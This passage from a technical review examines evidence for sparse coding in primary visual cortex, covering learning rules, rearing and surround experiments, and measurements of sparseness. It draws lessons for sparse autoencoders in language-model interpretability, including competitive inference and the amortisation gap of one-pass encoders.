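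Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why so many methods agree. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when its input and the receiving neuron are active together. In the nonlinear version, the change in the weights w for an input x is proportional to

x f(wᵀx)

where wᵀx is the neuron's total input and f is some nonlinear function. This rule searches for weights that maximise the average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. Brito and Gerstner show that the sparse coding update for a single unit has this form, with f determined by the penalty, apart from a term that only rescales the weights. ICA and several models of synaptic change have the same form with other choices of f.

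Brito and Gerstner then tried ten functions on patches of natural images. Seven gave localised, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of those seven gave patterns that looked random. The other three were special cases, either linear or symmetric. Localised, oriented filters emerge because most of their outputs on natural scenes are near zero and a few are very large. Any rule that favours such long-tailed outputs will therefore produce these filters, and according to Brito and Gerstner about half of all possible functions favour them. They conclude that learning these filters requires neither an overcomplete dictionary nor sparse activity across the network.

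Brito and Gerstner's finding undercuts the stronger claim that V1 receptive fields have their shapes because the cortex minimises activity while preserving the image. The successful rules still favour lifetime sparseness in a loose sense, because a filter with long-tailed outputs responds strongly to few inputs.

*Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned sparse coding without that objective being written into it. The model had 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory spiking neurons. They received input from 512 simulated cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between eye and cortex, with separate cells for light and dark. Connections changed according to the relative timing of spikes, using rules fitted to experiments. After training on natural images, the neurons had Gabor-like fields, responded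 to few stimuli and fired largely independently of each other.

Ruslim and colleagues describe this sparseness as emergent, but a separate rule helped produce it by adjusting each neuron's threshold to hold its average firing rate at a target they had chosen. The rule for connections between excitatory neurons is also mathematically equivalent to one of the older learning rules in Brito and Gerstner's family, so the Gabor-like fields are expected from Brito and Gerstner's analysis. The model makes it more plausible that cortex could learn such a code with the mechanisms it has, but gives little reason to prefer sparse coding to other accounts of why cortex does so.

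### Changing what the animal sees

A stronger test of sparse coding is to change the visual input and check whether the theory predicts the new receptive fields. Simple cells have some of their structure before an animal opens its eyes, so a match under normal conditions could reflect evolution or early development instead of learning from images. Results from animals with abnormal early vision are harder to explain that way.

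Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, simulated six such conditions from the literature on cats. They filtered pairs of images, one for each eye, to imitate what the animals had seen, and trained their models on the filtered images.

| Condition | What the cats saw | Main change in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | One orientation in both eyes | More cells for that orientation, and more cells driven by both eyes |
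| Orthogonal | Horizontal lines in one eye, vertical in the other | Fewer cells driven by both eyes; each eye's cells favour the orientation it saw |
| Monocular | Input to one eye only | Most cells respond only to the open eye |
| Alternating monocular | Input to one eye at a time, in alternation | Both eyes equally represented, but by separate cells |
| Partial monocular | Mostly one eye, with a little binocular experience | Both eyes almost equally represented, with few cells driven by both |
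| Strabismic | Misaligned eyes | Normal range of orientations, with few cells driven by both eyes |

The models reproduced the main change in every condition. The correlation between the two eyes' images explains much of this result. If a cat sees with only one eye at a time, no pattern occurs in both eyes at once, so an element that spans both eyes describes any input poorly. Stripes have the opposite effect because they make the two eyes' images more alike.

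These successes are mostly qualitative, and the experimental results sometimes vary too widely to test a model closely. In stripe-rearing experiments, one group found about 60% more cortical area devoted to the experienced orientation, while another found that the representation of that orientation grew three to six times. Hunt and colleagues also had to mix 10% normal images into the striped ones to keep training stable.

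Hunt and colleagues used ICA, k-means clustering and a product of experts, and all three fitted about equally well. K-means assigns each input to a single cluster, so it amounts to a local code. A product of experts learns a set of filters that together determine how probable an image is. The results therefore support the broad idea that V1 adapts to the sparse structure of its input, but they cannot show how many cells should be active at once, or that V1 uses the 1996 objective rather than ICA.

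Hunt and colleagues also designed a condition that experimenters had not yet tried, in which animals are raised with visual noise sparser than natural scenes. Their models predict that these animals will develop tiny, highly localised receptive fields quite unlike those of normal simple cells, even if they also see some natural images. This prediction is riskier than the other six because nobody knew the result when it was made.

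### Stimuli outside the receptive field

Sparse coding and plain ICA predict different cell responses after training. An ICA filter is linear, so its response to a whole image is the sum of its responses to the parts. If something in the surroundings evokes no response alone, adding it to a stimulus in the receptive field should not change the response. In real V1 cells, it often does change the response. For example, some cells are end-stopped, meaning they respond well to a short bar at the right angle but less when the bar extends beyond the receptive field.

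Competition between elements can produce this effect. Suppose an image has three pixels and a dictionary has two elements, one covering only the middle pixel and the other covering all three equally. The first element alone exactly reproduces a short bar (0, 1, 0). The second alone exactly reproduces a long bar (1, 1, 1), so the sparse solution for the long bar leaves the first element inactive. A linear filter on the middle pixel would respond equally to both bars.

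Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, tested a full-sized version of this idea. They trained a dictionary on natural images and computed the weights with a simulated circuit in which units with overlapping elements influence each other. They then repeated published experiments on 72 of the circuit's units, matching the original stimuli and analyses as closely as possible.

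With a single set of parameters, the model reproduced end-stopping and several other effects. For instance, many V1 cells respond less as a patch of stripes grows beyond a certain size, and that size is larger at low contrast. Some model units behaved the same way. As in recordings from cats, most model units showed little suppression from the surroundings and a few showed a lot. Between low and high contrast, an index of suppression changed by an average of 0.06 in macaques and 0.02 in the model. The model matched experiments less well on preferred size, which grew at low contrast by an average factor of 1.16, less than experimenters usually report.

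These results are better evidence for sparse coding than the filter shapes are. Zhu and Rozell trained the dictionary only for sparse reconstruction, and the surround effects appeared without further tuning. Olshausen and Field had argued in 1997 that overlapping dictionary elements should produce interactions of this general kind, which plain ICA lacks.

Other explanations remain possible. Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that another model had already reproduced nearly all the same effects, although sparsity was not its only objective. Some laboratories also reported much more surround suppression than others, and Zhu and Rozell found that a higher sparsity setting let their model match those results too. Because the model can fit both of these conflicting findings, its fit to either one is weaker evidence for it.

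Models of V1 can also be tested on how well they predict the responses of individual cells. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compares neural networks that predict the activity of macaque V1 neurons. Networks whose first stage used elements learned by sparse coding did much better than those that used standard Gabor filters, especially for neurons that prefer complex patterns. This suggests that learned dictionaries contain useful shapes that the textbook description of V1 leaves out. Because the comparison was with Gabor filters, it does not show that sparse coding is the only way to learn these shapes.

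### The other 85%

Simple cells that experimenters can find and characterise are only part of V1. In the mid-2000s, Olshausen and Field estimated that about 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. They calculated the explained portion by multiplying the share of V1 neurons that experimenters had adequately sampled by the share of those neurons' responses that existing models could explain.

In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates the share of V1 neurons that experimenters have adequately sampled. They miss an estimated 5–10% of neurons because the impulses are too small for the electrode to pick up, another 5–10% because the neurons do not respond to the stimuli used, and 50–60% because the neurons fire too rarely to attract attention. Even allowing for overlap among these groups, Olshausen considers 40% a generous figure for the share adequately sampled. If models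 explain about 40% of those neurons' responses, they account for 16% of V1 (40% of 40%), leaving roughly 85% unexplained.

The estimate of the largest loss, from low firing rates, comes from a calculation. If average rates across neurons follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one impulse per second, an experimenter who overlooks every neuron below that rate misses 63% of the population. The remaining neurons average two impulses per second, twice the true mean. If the true mean is four impulses per second, overlooking neurons that fire less than once per second misses only 22%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the cortex's true average firing rate, for which direct evidence was scarce.

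The 85% figure is a rough judgement, but a serious argument supports it. Olshausen also points out that experiments use biased stimuli. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible images of only 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels, so any experiment tests a tiny selection, usually bars, spots and gratings. He adds that the pressure to tell a story leads researchers to show where a theory works instead of where it fails. The LGN also provides less than 5% of the excitatory input to its main target layer in V1, so a cell's response must depend on much besides its own filter.

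This criticism was aimed at the standard account of a V1 cell as a filter followed by a few simple nonlinear steps, not at sparse coding. In a companion talk, *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen proposed sparse coding as part of the answer. But the estimate limits what the comparisons with macaque cells can establish. They used neurons that were active enough to record, responded to the chosen stimuli and had receptive fields that a Gabor function could fit. Even if sparse coding matches those neurons, the rest of V1 could use a very different code.

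### Recognisable latents as evidence

Researchers usually support the third premise, that an SAE recovers the language model's own features, by pointing out that many latents match recognisable concepts. This resembles the argument from Gabor-like filters. The vision papers do not discuss language models, so applying the lessons of V1 here is an inference.

In V1, recognisable elements were weak evidence for any one objective, because the structure of natural images was enough to produce them under many different objectives. Text also has strong structure, since topics, names and phrases recur but each is absent from most passages. Activations computed from text will carry some of that structure, so an SAE might find latents for familiar topics even if the model's later layers do not use the corresponding directions. Researchers can test whether the structure of text is enough to produce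 such latents by training SAEs on the activations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about language.

The rearing studies suggest another test. A researcher could train two small language models on texts that differ in one controlled way, such as whether two topics appear together, and predict beforehand how the models' dictionaries should differ. If the predictions held, they would show that the latents depend on the training data. As in the cat studies, several algorithms might pass the test, so success would not establish which dictionary captures the model's own features.

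A test modelled on the surround experiments would come closer to testing the premise. Researchers would fit a dictionary on ordinary text, then use it to predict how the language model responds to unusual combinations of features, including cases where one feature should weaken the effect of another. Dictionaries that reconstruct ordinary activations equally well could make different predictions for these combinations. Such experiments are far easier on a language model than on a cat, because researchers can record every unit and retrain the model as often as their budget allows. They would still need to count the latents that nobody can name, or they would repeat the sampling problem that Olshausen described in V1.

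## Is activity in visual cortex sparse, and is it optimised to be?

Many learning objectives produce filters like those of V1 cells, so filter shapes alone cannot show that V1 uses a sparse code. Measurements of the cells' activity provide more direct evidence on whether only a few cells respond to a natural image, and whether the cortex has organised itself to keep that number low. These are separate questions, because any highly selective cell is quiet most of the time, so few cells could respond even if the cortex had not organised itself for sparseness.

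### Natural films and the surround

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Each monkey held its gaze still while watching a film that imitated what reaches a monkey's eyes as it looks around a photograph. The film showed the view through a circular window that moved over the photograph along an artificial path of pauses and jumps. The window was one to four times as wide as the cell's receptive field.

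Lifetime sparseness averaged 0.41 with the smallest window and 0.62 with the largest. A purely linear filter would have had the same sparseness with both. In the 36 cells that Vinje and Gallant analysed further, the surround significantly changed the response to 29% of the film frames, and it reduced responses about 4.5 times as often as it increased them. The surround also made the cells' responses less alike. If each cell's responses to the film form a vector, an upper estimate of the angle between two cells' vectors averaged 51 degrees with the smallest window and 67 degrees with the largest, which is still smaller than the angle between unrelated responses.

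Overcomplete sparse coding predicts interactions of this kind, and Vinje and Gallant concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the structure of natural scenes. Two of their checks weaken that conclusion. Cells often fired a burst just after each jump, and the film frames lasted only 14 milliseconds. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses over each pause, sparseness fell from 0.62 to 0.45 for the largest window and from 0.41 to 0.23 for the smallest. An exponential distribution scores 0.5, so with the largest window V1 went from more sparse than an exponential to less sparse. They also showed 22 of the cells rapidly changing gratings, and sparseness did not differ significantly from that for the natural films. Gratings lack most of the structure of natural scenes, so this result counts against a code that is sparse specifically for natural scenes.

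*Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* notes that the surround's effect of increasing sparseness may be limited to excitatory cells, since another group had reported the opposite effect in inhibitory cells.

### Half a percent of cells

Vinje and Gallant recorded one cell at a time and had to infer how the population behaved. Tang, Zhang and colleagues observed about 1,000 cells at once in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018). They gave V1 cells in two macaques the gene for a protein that brightens when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. They then used a microscope to film a patch of cortex less than a millimetre across while the awake monkeys viewed 2,250 natural images, each at least three times.

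The patches contained 1,225 responding cells in one monkey and 982 in the other. On average, an image strongly activated six cells (0.49%) in the first monkey and about four (0.42%) in the second. A response counted as strong if it exceeded half of that cell's largest response to any image in the set. Tang and colleagues preferred this criterion to the usual sparseness formula because calcium signals are unreliable below about 10 impulses per second and have an uncertain baseline.

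The half-peak criterion ignores every response below half the cell's maximum, so a cell that responds at 40% of its peak to hundreds of images scores the same as one that is silent for all of them. The figure also depends on the number of images. If a cell's responses follow an exponential distribution, its largest response to n images is typically about ln n times its average response, and about 1/√n of its responses exceed half of that maximum. The same cell would therefore respond "strongly" to about 10% of the images in a set of 100, but to only about 2% in a set of 2,250. The abstract of the macaque study describes the result as a tenfold increase over earlier estimates of sparseness, and some of that increase could come from using more images. The measured 0.5% is still well below 2%, so the responses were more sharply peaked than exponential ones would be.

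Tang and colleagues also measured lifetime sparseness in the same way. On average, a cell responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other. These averages must equal the population figures, although Tang and colleagues present the agreement as a finding. Both measures count the responses above half the cell's peak and divide by the number of cells times the number of images. The first monkey had about 13,500 such responses across 1,225 cells and 2,250 images. That is about six cells per image, or 11 images per cell, and both are 0.49% of the possible total however the responses are distributed.

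Because each cell has its own threshold, every cell must also respond strongly to at least one image. The criterion therefore cannot detect pseudosparseness, in which the same cells dominate the response to every stimulus. Lehky and colleagues warn that normalising each neuron separately can make pseudosparseness seem close to zero. When they reanalysed V1 recordings without such normalisation, the average correlation between responses to different natural images was about 0.72. In their model, much of this correlation comes from differences in the cells' baseline firing, which calcium imaging measures poorly.

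### What the weaker responses contribute

Tang and colleagues tested whether a few strong responses carry most of the information about an image or the many weak ones add a lot. They tried to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen on a given trial. Their decoder averaged the population's responses to each image over two presentations, then matched the response on the third presentation to the nearest average. Using all the responses, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing.

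With only the strongest 0.5% of responses kept and the rest set to zero, the decoder's accuracy was 28% and 21% in the two monkeys, about half its accuracy with the full data. Removing only the strongest 0.5% also cut accuracy by about half. To reach 99% of its full accuracy, the decoder needed the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other.

The strongest responses therefore carry far more than their share of the information, but the weaker ones matter too. Tang and colleagues suggest that many V1 neurons may resemble highly specific "grandmother neurons", while allowing that they work as part of a sparse population code. The decoding results fit a sparse population code much better. The 0.5% in the decoding test also differs from the 0.5% in the headline result, because the decoding test ranked responses by absolute size and the headline measure ranked them relative to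 each cell's peak. When Tang and colleagues used the relative ranking for decoding, the decoder needed the top 1.5% of responses to reach half of the full accuracy.

### Most cells respond to something

Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, used calcium imaging in mice and a different criterion for a response. They counted a cell as responding to an image if its brightness differed reliably from the baseline and rose by more than 10%. In anaesthetised mice, 2.5% of cells responded to a typical image from a set of 200, but 85% responded to at least one image. Cells that responded to any image therefore responded to about six on average. In awake mice, the figures were 1.5% and 82%.

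Any two images also shared only about 5% of their responsive cells, so it is unlikely that the same few cells always dominated. Unlike a local code, this arrangement lets a few hundred cells represent many images through different combinations of active cells.

By the standard formula, however, population sparseness in these anaesthetised mice was only 0.36. If 2.5% of the cells had responded equally and the rest had been silent, sparseness would have been about 0.98. Much of the difference must come from the other 97.5%, whose activity was below the criterion but not zero. The same recordings can therefore support a claim that activity is very sparse or only moderately sparse, depending on the measure.

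Yoshida and Ohki also reconstructed the images from the cells' responses, estimating each visual feature as a weighted sum of those responses. About 20 highly responsive cells gave the best reconstruction, and adding the remaining cells made it worse. The apparent conflict with the macaque results may reflect the different tasks. Telling 2,250 images apart can depend on slight differences in weak responses, while in a weighted sum those responses may add more noise than signal. The reconstructions were also rough. Across the anaesthetised mice, the typical correlation between reconstructed and original pixels was 0.33, and the reconstructions captured almost none of the finest detail tested.

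The set of cells that fired varied considerably between presentations of the same image, but the reconstruction changed little. The correlation between a single trial and the average over trials was typically 0.40 for the pattern of responses and 0.85 for the reconstructed image. Yoshida and Ohki attribute this to partial overlap between the cells' receptive fields, which lets different cells represent the same part of the image on different trials. This overlap makes the representation more reliable, but it also means that more than one set of active cells can represent the same image.

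Each direction of a moving grating activated 12.5% of mouse cells, five times the figure for a natural image. The stimuli were not well matched, because each grating moved for four seconds, whereas each image appeared in flashes of a fifth of a second. The difference therefore may not show that the code is adapted to natural scenes, a conclusion that would be contrary to Vinje and Gallant's result.

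The newest recordings, from late 2026, support a more moderate view of V1 as a whole. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports a continuous range of cells in macaques, from those that respond to few images to those whose firing rises and falls around a substantial baseline. It describes coding in visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse. The study used electrodes, which can detect reductions in low firing rates that calcium imaging would probably miss.

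### Cells that electrodes miss

Electrode recordings tend to make the cortex look less sparse than it is, because they miss many of the quiet cells in Olshausen's estimate. In *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, Barth and Poulet (2012) reviewed results from less biased methods in several sensory areas and concluded that a minority of neurons produce most of the impulses. Cells in the upper layers fire least, and some are silent, although the voltage inside upper-layer cells fluctuates in a "decidedly non-sparse" way. Tang and colleagues imaged only an upper layer, so their 0.5% figure may not apply to deeper layers.

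Imaging reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. Many cells in the macaque study were too dim at rest to see, so Tang and colleagues located them by their responses. This left out any cell that never responded to an image. If there were many such cells, the share active for each image would be lower than 0.5%. Yoshida and Ohki located most of their cells by shape, so their 85% is better evidence that most cells take part.

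The animal's behaviour also affects how many cells respond. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 V1 neurons in two macaques that first held their gaze still as an image appeared and then explored it freely. Of these neurons, 53% responded when the image appeared and 86% responded when the monkeys' eyes came to rest on a new part of it. The second group included 74 neurons that had not responded when the image appeared.

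More neurons responded during free viewing, but they were no less selective. Lifetime sparseness rose significantly in the upper layers and did not change significantly in the others. Ito and colleagues attribute the difference to signals from elsewhere in the brain that accompany the monkey's own eye movements. The monkeys did tend to look at areas of higher contrast, but neurons that responded in both situations did not fire more strongly during free viewing, so contrast is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Weak responses to fixations may also have been easier to detect, because each trial included only one image onset but an average of 14 or 18 fixations, depending on the monkey. Even so, a neuron that seems unresponsive to a flashed image may well respond when the animal looks around freely.

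### Development and anaesthesia

The recordings provide reasonably firm evidence that few V1 cells respond strongly to any one natural image, at least in the upper layers, though many more respond weakly. They do not show whether the cortex is optimised for sparseness. Berkes and colleagues tested this by comparing sparseness across conditions where it should change in a predictable direction if the cortex were optimised for it.

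Berkes and colleagues first predicted that if V1 adapts to natural scenes by making its responses sparser, sparseness should increase as a young animal gains visual experience. They confirmed that sparseness increased in a standard sparse coding model as it was trained on natural images. They then showed scenes from a film to 15 ferrets aged from about 30 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. In the ferrets, population, lifetime and activity sparseness all fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79. The cells' activity also became more interdependent, the opposite of what redundancy reduction would predict.

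Their second prediction concerned competition between cells. Suppose two units contribute to an input y = x₁ + 1.3x₂, and y is 2. Either unit can account for the input alone, with x₁ = 2 or x₂ = 1.54, or both can be partly active, for example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.77. In a sparse coding network, only one unit ends up active because the units inhibit each other. When Berkes and colleagues weakened this inhibition in their model, several units responded to the same input and sparseness fell.

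At low doses, the anaesthetic isoflurane appears to leave most of the input from the eyes intact while disrupting signals within the cortex and from higher areas. If those signals make V1 activity sparser, isoflurane should make it less sparse. In recordings of 39 units from three rats, all three measures of sparseness rose instead. Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively optimise sparseness, and that the high values in earlier studies were probably a side effect of selective neurons or, in some cases, of anaesthesia.

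Both experiments have weaknesses. Each ferret electrode picked up several cells at once, which lowers the measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between ages, but it could if the number of cells per electrode changed as the animals grew. In the rats, isoflurane reduced background activity as well as responses to the stimulus. Subtracting a constant from every firing rate raises the standard sparseness score, so a quieter background could account for some of the increase. This explanation is less convincing for activity sparseness, which Berkes and colleagues describe as unaffected by such changes. Urethane had the opposite effect on strong responses in the mouse whisker recordings, so the result may also be specific to isoflurane.

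### How sparse coding models can become less sparse

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that sparse coding does not require sparseness to increase during learning. They ran pairs of simulations with SAILnet, the spiking network whose units adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate, and with Olshausen and Field's original program. The simulations in each pair differed only in their starting conditions.

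| Model | Starting conditions | Sparseness during learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAILnet | High thresholds and strong inhibition | Falls |
| SAILnet | Lower thresholds and weaker inhibition | Rises |
| Olshausen and Field's | Short dictionary elements | Falls |
| Olshausen and Field's | Long dictionary elements | Rises |

In both models, the settings determine the level of sparseness that training reaches. A network that starts above that level becomes less sparse as it learns. In Olshausen and Field's model, short elements need large weights to reconstruct an image, and the penalty on large weights switches off units that would improve the reconstruction only slightly. As training lengthens the elements, they need smaller weights, so the penalty switches off fewer units.

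Both versions of SAILnet ended with similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched those of 250 macaque cells about equally well. When Zylberberg and DeWeese grouped simulated cells to imitate electrodes that record several cells at once, sparseness changed more than it did for single cells. The ferret recordings may therefore exaggerate how much sparseness declined, though it probably did decline.

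The reply shows that a fall in sparseness during development does not rule out sparse coding. Separate measurements would be needed to show that ferret V1 begins with thresholds and inhibition like those in the simulation. But if a sparse coding model can become more or less sparse depending on how it starts, neither a rise nor a fall in sparseness in a young animal would be much of a test of the theory. Zylberberg and DeWeese accept this, writing that such trends are "not very informative about the objective function".

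They leave the other findings largely unanswered, but acknowledge that the growing interdependence between cells conflicts with redundancy reduction and that the difference between awake and anaesthetised animals may be a further challenge. The exchange therefore undermines the strong claim that the cortex makes its activity as sparse as it can. A weaker claim survives, that V1 keeps its activity near some set level and learns useful features within that limit. This claim is harder to test because the theory does not predict the level.

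### Sparse activity as a by-product

Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012) warn in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* that "sparse coding and sparse activity are not the same thing". The distinction matters for the second premise behind SAEs, that few features are active at once. None of the recordings involve language models, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose a language model represents 10,000 properties of text, each present on one token in 1,000. The average token would then have ten of them. A researcher could find the direction for each property by training an ordinary classifier on labelled examples, with no sparsity penalty, and the detectors would still be inactive on most tokens. They would be sparse because the properties are rare, so their sparseness would not show that searching for sparse directions was the right way to find them.

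Searching for sparse features could also miss common ones. In mostly English text, a latent for "this passage is in English" would be active on nearly every token and incur the sparsity penalty each time, even if the model relied on that property constantly. Labelled classifiers do not assume sparseness, so researchers could use them to partly check whether features are sparse, by counting how many known properties are present in the activations for each token. This check would cover only properties that someone has thought to label.

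The macaque decoding results suggest another check. Researchers could keep only the strongest few latents on each token, rebuild the activation from them and measure how much worse the language model predicts text. They could then add weaker latents until performance stopped improving. If most of the lost performance came back only after many weak latents were added, the strongest few would poorly describe what the model represents, even if each one seemed clear.

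Language models remove the sampling bias that affects recordings from animals, because researchers can read every unit, even those that rarely respond. The choice of text still matters, since a unit may seem inactive only because the sample lacks whatever would activate it. Researchers also still have to infer the model's features, because they can read only its units directly. An SAE trained on too few examples of a rare property may never learn a latent for it, so a bias against rare features can return at that stage.

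## Finding the sparse code: iterative inference and one-pass encoders

Even with the right dictionary, a model still has to compute which elements are present in a given input, a step called inference. Olshausen and Field's model runs a new search for the weights on each image patch, while an SAE computes them in one pass through its encoder. The two methods can produce different codes from the same dictionary. An SAE latent can therefore be inactive when its feature is present, or active when the feature is absent, even if training has found the right direction for that feature.

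### Why units have to compete

In an overcomplete dictionary, some weighted combinations of elements sum to zero. Adding one of these combinations to a code changes the weights but not the reconstruction. Every input the dictionary can reconstruct therefore has infinitely many exact codes.

The two-unit example from Berkes and colleagues, y = x₁ + 1.3x₂ with y = 2, shows how the basic SAE's penalty, called an L1 penalty, ranks such codes:

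| Code (x₁, x₂) | Active units | L1 penalty (sum of the weights' sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1.54) | 1 | 1.54 |
| (1, 0.77) | 2 | 1.77 |

The penalty is lowest for the second code only because the second element is longer and needs a smaller weight. If both elements had length 1, as an SAE's decoder directions do, the penalty would be 2 for every code with nonnegative weights, including (1, 1), so it would not favour a sparse code. This is an extreme case because the two elements point in exactly the same direction. When directions differ, the penalty usually favours codes with few active units. Berkes and colleagues used a different penalty, which makes both sparse codes more probable than the mixtures between them.

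Now suppose a one-pass encoder multiplies y by each element and keeps any result above 1. The results are 2 and 2.6, so both units are active, and the reconstruction is 2 + 1.3 × 2.6 = 5.38 instead of 2. The encoder computes each activation as if that unit alone had to reconstruct the whole input. Smaller encoder weights could correct the total, but with a low threshold both units would stay active. Training could also switch the first unit off permanently. That does no harm here, because the second unit can replace it, but in a larger dictionary it could lose a feature.

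To avoid this, a unit needs to become less active when another unit already accounts for the input. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a wet lawn, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely, even though the evidence from the lawn has not changed.

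### The locally competitive algorithm

In 2008, Rozell and colleagues published the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which finds a sparse code through competition in a simple circuit. Each unit has an internal level uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and an output aᵢ. For elements of length 1 and nonnegative codes, the rules are

τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σ Gᵢⱼ aⱼ, summed over all j other than i

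aᵢ = uᵢ − λ if uᵢ is above λ, and 0 otherwise

Here τ sets the speed and λ is a threshold. For each input, the circuit goes through these steps:

1. Each unit computes its drive bᵢ, the dot product of its element with the input. The drive then stays constant.
2. All levels start at zero and move towards their drives. A unit below the threshold has no output and does not affect the others.
3. A unit that passes the threshold inhibits each other unit in proportion to its own output and to Gᵢⱼ, the dot product of their elements. Units with perpendicular elements leave each other alone, and units whose elements point in partly opposite directions excite each other.
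4. The levels keep adjusting until they settle, and the outputs are then the code.

Suppose two elements have an overlap of 0.6, the input is twice the first element, and the threshold is 0.1. The drives are 2 and 1.2, so both units become active at first. As the first unit's output grows, it lowers the second unit's level. The first unit settles at an output of 1.9, and the second settles at a level of 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.9 = 0.06, which is below the threshold, so it is silent. A one-pass encoder with the same elements and threshold would give outputs of 1.9 and 1.1.

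LCA with this threshold rule minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks the weights of active units, so the first unit settles at 1.9 instead of 2. Units compete according to their overlap, as in Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, but LCA's threshold gives exact zeros. Zhu and Rozell used LCA to reproduce the effects of stimuli outside a V1 cell's receptive field.

### What one-pass encoders can detect

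An SAE encoder computes something like LCA's drives, then applies a nonlinear rule to turn them into the code, without LCA's inhibition. Because the encoder's directions can differ from the decoder's, training can reduce some of the interference that other features typically cause. However, the encoder cannot adjust this correction to the features that are active on a particular token.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of rule limits which concepts a latent can pick out. It uses the neuroscience term "receptive field" for the set of activations on which a latent is active. A latent can respond to only one concept only if its receptive field matches how the model arranges that concept.

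| Encoder | Rule | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Set negative values to zero | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Keep the full value above a learned threshold, otherwise zero | On one side of a flat boundary | The same as ReLU |
| TopK | Keep the k largest values | In a group of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |

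A ReLU latent has a flat boundary between active and inactive, which fails when a vector's length carries meaning. If a model represents two items with vectors of different lengths in the same direction, any ReLU latent that is active for the shorter vector, but not when the activation is zero, is also active for the longer one. TopK allows more flexible regions because it keeps only the k largest latents, so whether one is active depends on the others. But it uses the same number of latents whether a concept needs one dimension or several. It also ignores overlap, so two latents with nearly the same direction can both be in the top k.

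Hindupur and colleagues tested the three encoders on toy data, on model activations and on larger natural datasets. The encoders missed concepts whose arrangement broke their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues designed a new encoder, SpaDE, for those arrangements, and it recovered concepts that the others missed. The results give good reason not to treat the features found by one type of SAE as a neutral list of a model's concepts, but they do not establish which arrangement is most common in language models.

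### The amortisation gap

An SAE does most of its computation during training, so inference on each later input takes little. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best code for every activation.

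*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a basic SAE encoder cannot meet this condition when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even where compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that a better method could succeed.

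The three arrows that illustrated superposition, set 120 degrees apart in a plane, show why. Call them f₁, f₂ and f₃, and let w be the encoder's weights for the first latent.

- When only f₁ is present at strength 1, the latent should equal 1, so w·f₁ = 1.
- When f₁ and f₂ are both present at strength 1, the latent should still equal 1, so w·f₂ = 0.
- The same argument for f₁ and f₃ gives w·f₃ = 0.

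But the three arrows add up to zero, so f₁ = −(f₂ + f₃), and w·f₁ must be 0 instead of 1. No weights satisfy all three conditions. A TopK rule with k = 2 that uses the arrows as weights would pick the right two latents when two features are active, but it would give 0.5 for each. In LCA, the two active units excite each other because their arrows point in partly opposite directions. With a threshold of 0.1, they settle at 0.8, and the result approaches 1 as the threshold shrinks.

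The general proof extends this argument to N features in M dimensions, where M is less than N. The encoder can give correct results for every pair only if no feature contributes to another feature's latent. The product of the model's projection and the encoder's weights would then have to be a diagonal matrix with N nonzero entries, which has rank N. But the projection has only M dimensions, so the product's rank cannot exceed M.

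Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for features that are either present or absent in noisy data. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum of the input can give the exact probability that the feature is present. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and BatchTopK encoders that use a fixed threshold after training, but not TopK encoders, where each latent's activity depends on all the others.

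These theorems do not show how large the errors are in practice. O'Neill and colleagues require exact recovery of every possible sparse code, including rare and awkward ones. They point to earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can recover most codes from a random distribution if it starts close to the true dictionary.

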